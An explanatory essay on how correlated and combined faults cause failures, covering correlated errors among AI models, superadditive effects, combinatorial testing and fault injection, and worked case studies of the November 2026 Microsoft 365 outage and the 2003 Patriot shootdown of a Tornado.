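Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of the false claims, and at 0.26 they both accept 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% lowers the figure further, to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method of reading the models' internal states, shared errors rose slightly. A more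 accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one that merely comes from a different family.

Correlation between pairs is also not always enough to work out how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of questions, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, an eighth, or none.

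Chen (2026) measured this directly with 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8%. With only 17 such questions, a handful of faulty answer keys could account for much of the gap between the observed and predicted rates. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model unless something in the question indicated which model to trust.

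More models do not remove a shared error either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the variance of the average of N models' errors, where σ² is the variance for one model:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second remains. Gorbett and colleagues cite a measurement by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

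Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which AI traders bought and sold a single asset. With accurate information, the models' similar behaviour helped, because they all pushed the price towards its true value. When the researchers gave every trader the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This suggests that models with different designs still need different sources of information. However, each market used copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mix of models would have resisted the commentary better.

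### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures within about a week. Officials said there had been no coordinated cyberattack, which left a less obvious common cause or coincidence as the main explanations.

According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the website Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. The total can rise even when there are fewer outages, because one failure at a widely used service can produce a huge number of reports, and news coverage probably encourages more people to check and complain.

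Outages also cluster by chance. If five major outages happen at random in a typical month, a week with four or more should come once or twice a year. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said there was "very little that these incidents have in common".

The organisations' own explanations support this view. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) lists them as a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. All were routine work on conventional systems, and no two involved the same faulty part.

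The outages at the banks and the NSA may share a cause. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and organisations are hurrying to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to badly installed patches. Forlini also cites a report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Bank of America had already hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

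This evidence is second-hand, but its sources were in a position to know. Chase said it had an internal software bug, which is consistent with the claim because a bad patch can introduce a bug. The claim does not cover the air traffic or Microsoft failures, so it explains at most part of the cluster.

"Rushed patches" could also mean two things. If several banks installed the same faulty patch, they had a common-cause failure like CrowdStrike's, and withdrawing that patch would protect everyone else. If each made its own mistake with a different patch, they shared only the pressure to hurry. Suppose a company installs 1,000 patches a month and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an outage. Its monthly risk is about 10%. If the number of patches doubles and hurried testing makes each one twice as risky, the monthly risk rises to about 33%. If many companies hurried in this way, outages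 would become more common among them without any shared flaw. Records of which patches each bank installed, and when, would show which kind of failure occurred.

In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) makes the broader claim that enthusiasm for AI has led to bad management decisions and careless code review. Allen admits approving code without reading it thoroughly enough. This may be a real problem, but the count of major outages shows little sign of a widespread effect so far. If the underlying rate had doubled to ten a month, a month with three or fewer would occur only about once in a hundred months. The count could easily miss a smaller or very recent increase, and it may leave out failures on internal networks such as the NSA's.

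Rushing to install security patches makes common-cause failures more likely. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to wait to see whether a patch broke anything at other organisations before installing it, which amounted to an informal staged rollout across organisations. Waiting has become dangerous because attackers now exploit some flaws within days, but if everyone installs a patch on the first day, a faulty one reaches everyone at once. A company that cannot wait for others can still install the patch in stages on its own computers, starting with those whose failure would do the least harm.

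## How separate difficulties multiply one another's effect

In the example of hurried patching, doubling either the number of patches or the risk of each patch would raise the monthly risk of an outage from 9.5% to 18.1%. Doubling both would raise it to 33.0%, which is more than the 26.7% given by adding the two separate increases to the original figure.

Combined harm that exceeds the sum of the separate harms is a superadditive effect. If difficulty A alone causes a loss of L_A, B alone causes L_B, and the two together cause L_AB, the interaction between them is:

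I = L_AB − (L_A + L_B)

A combination is superadditive if I is positive and additive if it is zero. If I is negative, one difficulty masks some of the other's effect. For example, a car with a flat battery and an empty tank is no more stuck than a car with only one of these problems. Masking can mislead people who make repairs one at a time. A driver who replaces only the battery still cannot start the car and may conclude that the old battery was fine.

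### A queue with little margin

The simplest mathematical queue has one server, with requests that arrive at random and take a random time to process. If the server can handle an average of C requests a second and receives L, the average delay, including processing, is:

T = 1/(C − L)

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Capacity | Load | Margin | Average delay | Compared with normal |
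|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.033 seconds | 1 |
| Higher load | 100 | 85 | 15 | 0.067 seconds | 2 times |
| Lower capacity | 86 | 70 | 16 | 0.063 seconds | 1.9 times |
| Both | 86 | 85 | 1 | 1 second | 30 times |

Adding the two separate increases would predict a delay 2.9 times as long as normal. The losses of margin do add up, since 15 and 14 make 29 of the original 30, but the delay depends on how much margin is left and grows fastest when there is almost none. Using up the same margin is enough for the two difficulties to amplify each other's effect on the delay, even if neither affects the other directly.

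The effects of the same two changes are almost additive in a system with plenty of spare capacity. If capacity starts at 200, adding 15 to the load and taking 14 from the capacity together lengthen the delay by 29%, while their separate effects add up to 25%. A test on a quiet day may therefore give little indication of what the same two problems would do on a busy day.

The formula gives a long-run average. With a margin of one request a second, the queue takes several minutes to build up, so an overlap of a few seconds does much less harm. In a real service, though, long delays can also set off retries and lead to a metastable failure.

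### How often difficulties coincide

Suppose three conditions are each present 5% of the time, independently of one another. All three coincide 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or about one hour a year. Now suppose one of them is a storm, during which each of the other two is independently present 30% of the time. All three then coincide 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, or about 39 hours a year. Each condition could still be present 5% of the time overall, so someone checking the records for each one separately would see nothing unusual.

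Even without such a link, some combination of difficulties is much more likely to occur than any particular one. If a system faces twenty independent conditions, each present 5% of the time, at least three are present together about 7.5% of the time, or 660 hours a year. An investigator who calculates that an accident's exact combination of causes was extremely unlikely has therefore learned little about how safe the system was, because many other combinations could also have caused an accident.

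Difficulties often coincide because they share a cause. A heatwave increases demand for air conditioning and reduces the current that power lines can safely carry. Bad weather can degrade a driverless car's camera images in several ways at once. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of deliberately degraded driving videos, mentions rain combined with a partly blocked lens, and low light combined with motion blur, although each of its clips shows only one kind of degradation. Peak demand uses up a system's spare capacity just when its operators are busiest. Haste leads engineers to make more changes and leaves them less time to notice mistakes.

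Latent faults make coincidences more likely because they can persist for a long time. Suppose ten visible faults and ten latent ones appear in a system each year. If engineers repair each visible fault within a day but each latent fault goes unnoticed for two years, the system will usually contain no visible faults and about twenty latent ones. A trigger can therefore arrive long after the fault it acts on. CrowdStrike's mismatched inputs, for example, did no harm for five months until a new rule triggered the failure.

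Backups are especially likely to contain unnoticed faults, because nobody relies on them from day to day. Suppose a standby generator breaks down once in ten years on average, and its owner discovers this only at the next test. The generator will be broken about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4% if it is tested monthly. But each test or repair can also leave a backup disabled, as happened at Three Mile Island when maintenance workers left the valves closed.

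### Robots and language models under two difficulties

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how combined difficulties affect a machine-learning model that uses camera images and written instructions to control a simulated robot arm. They changed six conditions, such as the lighting and the camera position, one at a time and in all fifteen pairs, with 2,000 trials for each.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly tested four language models in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They rewrote questions with grammar and word choices meant to resemble those of second-language writers, added typing errors, or did both.

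The table shows success rates as percentages. For the open-ended requests, success means an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. The last column shows what the combined score would be if the separate losses simply added up.

| System | Difficulty A | Difficulty B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Both, if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | new background | moved camera | 97.1 | 85.8 | 57.3 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
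| Robot arm | rearranged objects | changed lighting | 97.1 | 71.8 | 82.1 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Robot arm | moved camera | changed starting pose | 97.1 | 57.3 | 39.1 | 19.1 | below zero |
| GPT-5.2, school mathematics | altered grammar | heavy typing errors | 96.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, open-ended requests | altered grammar | heavy typing errors | 67.9 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |

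A new background lowered the robot arm's score by about 11 points when the camera was in its usual place, but by almost 20 points when the camera had been moved. Rearranging the objects and changing the lighting together lowered the score by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Of the fifteen pairs of changes, six lowered the score by over two points more than the sum, two came close to the sum, and seven lowered it by less, because one change masked part of the other's effect. These counts are approximate because the score of 97.1 comes from a separate run.

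Much of the masking arises because a success rate cannot fall below zero, so two large losses cannot fully add up. Fei and colleagues therefore compare each pair with what independence would predict. Moving the camera preserves 59% of the arm's successes and changing the arm's starting pose preserves 40%, so together they should preserve about 24% if their effects are independent. That would give a success rate of 23%, but the measured rate was 19%. All fifteen pairs did worse than independence predicted, and the difference was statistically significant in twelve.

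Comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects helps estimate how many extra failures to expect, but finding out whether the difficulties interact requires comparing it with what independence would predict.

The language models showed less interaction. On school mathematics, the combined effect was additive on average. On a general knowledge test, it was additive for three models and showed masking for the fourth. Superadditive effects appeared mainly in open-ended tasks and were usually small. In one conversation test scored from 0 to 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost an average of 0.15 points more than the sum of its losses from each difficulty alone.

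The rewriting also damaged some of the questions. Liu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that questions with altered grammar kept their essential content only 60% to 73% of the time, depending on which first language the grammar imitated. Questions with the heaviest typing errors kept it 63% of the time. Some wrong answers therefore came from questions that no longer contained the necessary information, and a person would have failed those too.

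In driving systems, difficulties can also multiply one another's effect because the sensors act as backups for one another. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that detect objects by combining cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. Losing either some camera views or many of the lidar's readings had little effect on the models, but losing both at once substantially worsened their performance. Each sensor had been making up for the other's faults, so tests that impaired one sensor at a time made the models look safer than they were. The cameras did not make up for every lidar fault, however, as reducing the number of lidar beams considerably worsened performance even when all the cameras worked.

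### AI agents with several faults

AI agents also depend on tools that can fail. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 382 simulated professional tasks, such as directing deliveries or sorting emergency patients by urgency. In most of the tests, two brief faults occurred during each task. The models completed an average of 67.5% of tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% when faults produced visible errors such as timeouts, 53.4% when faults silently removed some of the data, and 54.4% when visible and silent faults were mixed.

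The models did slightly better with the mixture than with silent faults alone, but the total number of faults stayed the same, so the mixture contained only about half as many silent ones. If half the faults did half the harm, the models would have completed about 58% of the tasks. Eight of the nine did worse than this calculation predicts from their own scores, which suggests that the two kinds of fault together did somewhat more harm than the sum of their separate effects. An agent that has just recovered from a visible error may be more inclined to trust the next reply that looks normal, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Another language model simulated the tools, and its mistakes may have caused some of the failures.

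*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined tool faults with reworded instructions. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, succeeded 96.9% of the time under normal conditions, 88.1% with reworded instructions and 84.0% with both difficulties. Classifying this combination also requires the success rate with tool faults alone, for which the paper gives conflicting figures. In one experiment it was 96.25%, which would make the combination superadditive. In another, faults lowered the success rates of the two types of agent by 7.5 and 10 points, which would mean masking. Each combination had only about 80 runs, so a difference of a few points could also be chance.

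In the same study, a mixture of tool faults did less harm than rate limits alone, which temporarily block an agent from a tool it has used too often. Success was 96.25% with the mixture and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta suggests that varied faults may help agents adapt. A simpler explanation is that the mixture contained fewer rate limits. Its score is close to 96.7%, the average for the three kinds of fault that Gupta tested separately. The difference between the mixture and rate limits alone is also only two runs out of 80.

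Many tests still apply one difficulty at a time. *AgentPerturb* (2026), for instance, disturbs four kinds of information that an agent receives, but leaves combinations to future work. *DuMateBench* (2026) puts missing information, unstable conditions and noise into the same tasks, which is closer to ordinary work. However, researchers cannot tell from a combined score alone whether the difficulties added up or made one another worse. They also need a score for each difficulty on its own and a score with no difficulties.

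### How many factors a failure needs

Six difficulties that are each present or absent make 64 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Testers therefore need to know how many conditions a typical failure requires. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this from 1999 to 2004 by examining failures of conventional software, including fifteen years of medical device recalls.

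According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors (inputs or settings with particular values) caused most failures, and all or nearly all failures required no more than six. In a web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures, a pair of values caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing either condition alone would not have revealed the fault.

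NIST's *Our Research Program* describes later work that found the same limit, with no more than six factors interacting in any of thousands of failure reports. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which testing every pair of values could have found between 50% and 97% of faults, and one medical device failed only when four values occurred together.

NIST described its early evidence, from six studies, as "certainly not conclusive", and in one of those studies the researchers had planted the errors. Failure records may also miss the most complicated faults. If each necessary condition is present 10% of the time, a fault that needs two conditions will appear once in 100 runs, but a fault that needs seven will appear once in ten million. Such faults may be absent from the records because they do not exist, or only because they have rarely had a chance to appear.

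The results also concern settings inside ordinary programs. They are weaker evidence about machine-learning models, whose performance can decline gradually as conditions worsen, and about accidents that involve people and machinery as well as software.

### Testing combinations

If most failures need only a few factors, testers can cover every small combination without testing every large one. Suppose a driverless car has to cope with rain, darkness and crowds, each of which may be present or absent. There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair:

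| Test | Rain | Darkness | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Such a table is called a covering array, and the method is combinatorial testing. The four tests never include rain, darkness and crowds together, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. They also never include rain alone, so if test 4 failed, engineers would be unsure whether rain was enough to cause the failure.

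The more factors there are, the more tests can be avoided by covering only pairs of settings. Twenty factors with five settings each have about 95 trillion combinations, which would take three million years to test at one a second. Yet as few as 45 tests can cover every pair of settings, according to the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*. Covering every combination of settings for each group of six factors takes at least 15,625 tests, because any one group has that many combinations.

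NIST reports that in several studies, covering every group of four to six factors revealed all the faults that exhaustive testing found, but it warns that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects". Testers can only vary the factors they have thought of. They also have to divide a continuous quantity, such as temperature, into a few settings, and a fault may lie between two of them.

Machine learning increases the number of test runs needed. A conventional program usually gives the same result each time under the same conditions, so one run may be enough. An AI agent may succeed nine times out of ten, so testers have to repeat each combination to measure its success rate. The robot experiment needed 42,000 trials to cover six difficulties and their pairs. Covering every combination of the six in the same way would have taken 128,000.

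### Deliberate fault injection

Combinatorial testing helps engineers choose which conditions to test, while fault injection creates faults on purpose. Engineers switch off a server, delay a message or corrupt a reply, and check whether the system recovers. Netflix made the practice well known by causing failures in its live service. Fault injection is especially useful for finding latent faults in backups, because it puts the backup into use while engineers are ready to step in.

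A good experiment also has to separate the effect of the faults from the effect of the equipment that introduces them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a test that runs each of 25 tasks without a relay program between the agent and its tools, with a relay that changes nothing, and with a relay that follows 18 rules for introducing faults. Comparing the two relay conditions on the same task isolates the effect of the faults. But because the 18 rules are tested only as a set, this comparison cannot show which faults make one another worse.

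The same fault can also test different abilities, depending on when the agent sees contrary evidence. Suppose a tool falsely tells an agent that a customer's flight is refundable. If the agent sees the correct booking record before it issues the refund, the test measures whether it notices the contradiction. If the record arrives only afterwards, the agent has no evidence against the false reply when it acts. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore includes a fault only if contrary evidence can reach the agent before it first relies on the false information, and then checks when that evidence actually arrived.

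Differences in timing create far more possible scenarios than a list of faults would show. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one extra second determined whether the database recovered. The Patriot missile battery in the next section failed only after running continuously for many hours, so a short test would not have revealed the problem. Safety also limits what engineers can test, since a grid operator cannot black out a city to see whether the hospitals' generators start.

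Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test. Difficulties that share a cause are a sensible place to start, because they will occur together most often. A test of heat, high demand and a failed power line is more useful than one of three unrelated faults that may never coincide. Where safety permits, engineers should also run these tests near peak load, because in a system with plenty of margin, a dangerous combination can seem little worse than the separate difficulties added together.

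## Two combined failures step by step

Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026 under a combination of conditions that the company's load tests had not reproduced. In March 2003, a US missile battery shot down a British aircraft after several safeguards against friendly fire failed together.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email part of Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes. People in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). The systems that failed were conventional automation: gateway servers, which pass connections between users and Microsoft's services, and fixed rules that move traffic away from a server that stops responding. The outage also disrupted the AI assistant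 Copilot, but Microsoft does not describe it as part of the cause.

The latent fault came from an update that Microsoft wrote for these gateways and began installing in July. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Under heavy load, however, it caused lock contention. A lock prevents conflicting changes by letting only one processor core at a time use a piece of shared data. Other cores that need the data have to wait, and the more cores a server has, the more may be waiting.

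The load tests ran mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. Suppose each request takes a core one millisecond, and the core holds the lock for a twentieth of that time. A test server with 8 cores can process 8,000 requests a second, and even at full load the lock is busy only 40% of the time. A newer server with 32 cores should process 32,000, but that would require 1.6 seconds of lock time every second. The lock therefore limits the newer server to 20,000 requests a second, a rate that no load test on the smaller server could reach.

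### The three conditions

About fifteen hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, failed over from its own gateway to the one that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's servers were out of service, so each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic than usual. The gateways kept working in this state through the American night and the European morning, then failed when North American demand reached its daily peak.

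Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing servers to an unrelated issue from the day before, according to Constantin, but the final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes them to planned maintenance. The final report replaced the earlier one, so its explanation is the better one to rely on. Planned maintenance also makes the outage look more avoidable, because engineers can postpone it, or cut it short when another service's traffic arrives unexpectedly.

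The 32-core server shows how the three conditions could combine. Suppose, for illustration, that it normally receives 12,000 requests a second and 16,000 at the peak, and that Teams adds 10% to either figure.

| Conditions | Requests a second on each server | Share of the lock's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand only | 16,000 | 80% |
| Peak demand and Teams | 17,600 | 88% |
| Peak demand and 14% fewer servers | 18,600 | 93% |
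| Teams and 14% fewer servers, off-peak | 15,300 | 77% |
| All three | 20,500 | 102% |

Any two of the conditions leave some margin, but all three together exceed the limit. Without the defect, the same server could process 32,000 requests a second, and all three conditions would use only 64% of its capacity. Microsoft similarly says that the three conditions together were within the real gateways' normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. This is the company's own judgment, but it is plausible because large services plan for peaks, maintenance and failovers to overlap.

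### How the failure spread

When a server stopped responding, automatic rules sent its traffic to other servers, which brought them closer to the same limit. Redistributing load can bring down healthy machines, but here every gateway server also had the same defect, so the outage combined a cascade with a common-cause fault. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

*Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Infoblox, 2026) shows how quickly this happened, using traffic data that Infoblox's subsidiary Kentik collects from many broadband providers. Santiago and Chicago lost traffic first, just after 17:33 UTC, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half their normal traffic. By 17:52, the failure had reached London, Brazil and India. An hour after the collapse began, total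 Exchange traffic was down 84%.

Microsoft divides its network into partitions meant to keep a failure within one region. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible for Microsoft 365, acknowledged that these partitions did not stop the cascade. Teams and the file-storage services could switch to other gateways, and their traffic stayed close to normal in the Kentik data, but Exchange Online had no alternative path.

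Meanwhile, users' devices kept trying to connect. Attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. Microsoft's network stayed reachable throughout, as CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* points out, so the attempts kept arriving at servers that could not answer them. This retry storm made the failure metastable. Kentik's data cannot separate automatic retries from people reopening their email by hand, but both put load on the servers.

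### Why recovery took so long

Engineers usually deal with a bad update by rolling the software back to the previous version. They can also use feature flags to turn off a new piece of code without replacing the whole program. Lamanna said that neither method could quickly undo a change made several months earlier, probably because rollbacks are designed for recent changes, and returning to July's software would also have removed everything Microsoft had added since. Engineers instead had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty Windows code.

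Restarting the servers did not help by itself, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. Suppose a region needs 60 of its 100 servers for normal demand. If engineers restart ten, each one receives six times the traffic it can handle and fails again. With 68% more connection attempts, even 60 would be too few, because the region would need about 100.

Microsoft installed the repair on a large part of its equipment at once, in some cases more than half of a region, instead of in stages, because during a metastable failure a few repaired machines would fail before anyone could tell that the repair worked. Exchange traffic began to recover at about 11:20 UTC on November 13, after connection attempts had eased overnight and before the American working day began.

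The outage also slowed the removal of malicious messages that had already been delivered, because Microsoft's email security service could not get updated information about threats, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). All delayed business email eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for over 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices.

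### When the outage began

Published figures for the length of the outage range from under 18 hours to just over 30. Microsoft counts from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox counts from 17:35, when traffic collapsed, to 11:20 the next morning, when it began to return. Both starting times can be correct if some connections were already failing in the 75 minutes before the collapse, as Microsoft's earlier time implies.

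The longest figure, 30 hours and 5 minutes, appears in Office Watch's *30 hour Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). It matches the starting time of 10:05 shown on one of Microsoft's incident displays. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, concludes that this time was apparently an error, and Microsoft's later reports support his conclusion. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on November 14, after clearing the email backlog.

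### Which single change would have prevented it

Removing any one of the three conditions would probably have prevented the outage that day. Engineers had about fifteen hours before the American peak to move Teams back or return servers from maintenance. But they had no reason to, because the load looked normal for healthy servers. Avoiding one condition would still have left the defect in place for the next busy day.

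Load tests would have been a better remedy if they had used the same kind of server as Microsoft's production system and reached peak load with a realistic mix of traffic. Spiker reports that the traffic in Microsoft's test labs also differed from real traffic. A staged rollout in July would have been less useful, because the defect did no harm until the load was high enough.

Stronger partitions might have kept the outage to one region, although the first servers would still have failed. The drawback is that healthy regions could not have helped an overloaded one. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a service as large as Exchange Online, because partitions can limit the damage from undiscovered defects, including those that even a better load test would not trigger.

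Microsoft's repairs go beyond the faulty code. The company first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, by which time the failure may already have spread worldwide, and it plans better automatic notices by the end of 2026. Other work will continue into 2027, and some has no date yet, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Faster notices let customers switch to other ways of communicating but don't stop a cascade. The most important changes are to the partitions and to the automatic recovery process, which Microsoft admits it had not designed for a failure this broad.

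### The Patriot shootdown of March 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot was conventional automation. Its computer used fixed rules to classify the objects its radar detected, and the battery's crew then decided whether to fire.

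According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile homes in on radar, so it would have been heading for the crew. The inquiry concluded that the computer's rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, were too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have.

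Several checks could still have corrected the mistake. The battery sent the aircraft a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no reply. The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, and that the crew would have had no warning of this fault. The battery was also equipped to send a signal in a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded the codes.

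The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that a full connection would have provided. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

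In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the war. It found similar weaknesses: unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of information about aircraft, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The task force also judged the Patriot a substantial success against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop.

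At Microsoft, the conditions together created more load than the defective servers could handle. In the Tornado case, each condition instead removed a chance to correct the same wrong classification. The table shows the likely effect of changing one thing and leaving the rest as they were.

| Change | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower rules for classifying missiles | Probably, if the Tornado's flight path no longer fitted them | The computer might miss an unfamiliar missile |
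| A working transponder | Probably, because the battery's main identification equipment was working | Crews need a warning when the transponder fails |
| The second set of codes | Only if the transponder still had power | Units must distribute codes securely to every battery |
| Full communications | Perhaps, if someone recognised the aircraft within a minute | The battery would have had to wait for its equipment |
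| A longer wait before firing | Probably, because the aircraft's path would soon have changed | A real missile could have killed the crew |

Both sets of codes relied on the same transponder, so the second was not an independent backup for the first. If the transponder had lost all power, loading the codes would have made no difference. Narrower rules seem the best single change for this accident, because they would have worked without any equipment on the aircraft. But they would not have been enough for the whole war. Ten days later, another Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, which the system identified by different rules, and shot it down.

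*Machine Failing*, a study of four military software cases, including the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, looks for the decisive change much earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. Contractors typically design a system from a fixed list of requirements, and its future operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. An Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel found it so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway, partly because it had already spent so much money.

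Earlier testing by operators might well have exposed the broad classification rules and the lack of practice with false alarms, but it is less likely to have revealed an unknown fault in a British transponder. The study puts much of the blame on the distance between outside contractors and military users. However, Microsoft both wrote the gateway software and ran the servers, and its tests still did not match actual use, so bringing development and operation into one organisation is not enough to ensure realistic tests.

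### Does any accident look like a fatal combination in hindsight?

Both accounts start from a known disaster and work backwards, which can make its causes look more decisive than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975. Participants read about an unfamiliar historical conflict, and those who had been told how it ended judged that outcome more likely than the others did. An investigator who knows that an aircraft crashed may give too much weight to the irregularities that preceded the crash.

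Similar combinations also occur without causing harm. The Microsoft defect was present during more than 60 American weekday peaks between July and November without incident. The Defense Science Board's task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units in the war, which gave Patriots millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and they shot down two. Many of the batteries presumably had broad rules, imperfect equipment or hurried crews on nights when every aircraft returned safely.

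Some near misses look at least as alarming as the accidents. In 1979, according to *Machine Failing*, data from a training tape entered the US missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States took the first steps towards retaliation before officers established that no attack was under way. The two failures would look like a fatal combination if war had followed. The difference seems to be that the officers could check other satellites and radars, and had more time to do so than the Tornado's attackers.

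The objection is right that we can learn little about risk from a list of conditions present before an accident unless we compare it with times when nothing went wrong. Suppose batteries lacked full communications equipment in 90% of mistaken shootdowns. If they also lacked it on 90% of uneventful nights, we could infer nothing about the danger from its absence. If they lacked it on only half of uneventful nights, a mistaken shootdown would be nine times as likely without the equipment as with it.

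Experiments could add to the evidence from this kind of comparison. Engineers can reproduce lock contention, whatever happened on November 12. Microsoft could put the July update on a production server, apply the load recorded that day, and remove one condition at a time. If the server survived without Teams traffic but failed with it, hindsight could not explain the difference. The causes of the Tornado's loss are harder to test because nobody can rerun a crew's decision under fire. Investigators could still replay recorded radar tracks through the Patriot's rules and count how many friendly aircraft the computer would have classified as missiles.

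Warnings from before an accident are even better evidence, and there was one before an earlier Patriot failure. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer measured time in tenths of a second, and a rounding error made each tenth wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After the computer had run continuously for 100 hours, the errors added up to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

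Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat the fault as urgent because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A restart every few hours would have prevented the failure. *Machine Failing* argues that this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause and had a remedy. That argument holds for the fault itself, but the specialists misjudged how likely crews were to run the computer long enough for the fault to become deadly. Organisations also receive many warnings about faults that never hurt anyone, so one accurate warning does not prove that they could have picked it out.

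Engineers can reduce the problem by recording combinations before they know the outcome. For example, Microsoft could log each time one service moves onto another's gateways while servers are down for maintenance, and note how much spare capacity remains at the next peak. If the overlap regularly used up most of the spare capacity, engineers could see the danger without waiting for an outage. Otherwise, investigators would have good reason to treat the overlap as ordinary and look harder at the defect.

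## How errors grow in chains and teams of AI agents

Microsoft's gateways and the Patriot's computer followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace each fault to a particular piece of code. In an AI agent, a machine-learning model chooses every step, and it may get the same kind of step right a hundred times and wrong the next. Even a rare error has many chances to occur in a long task.

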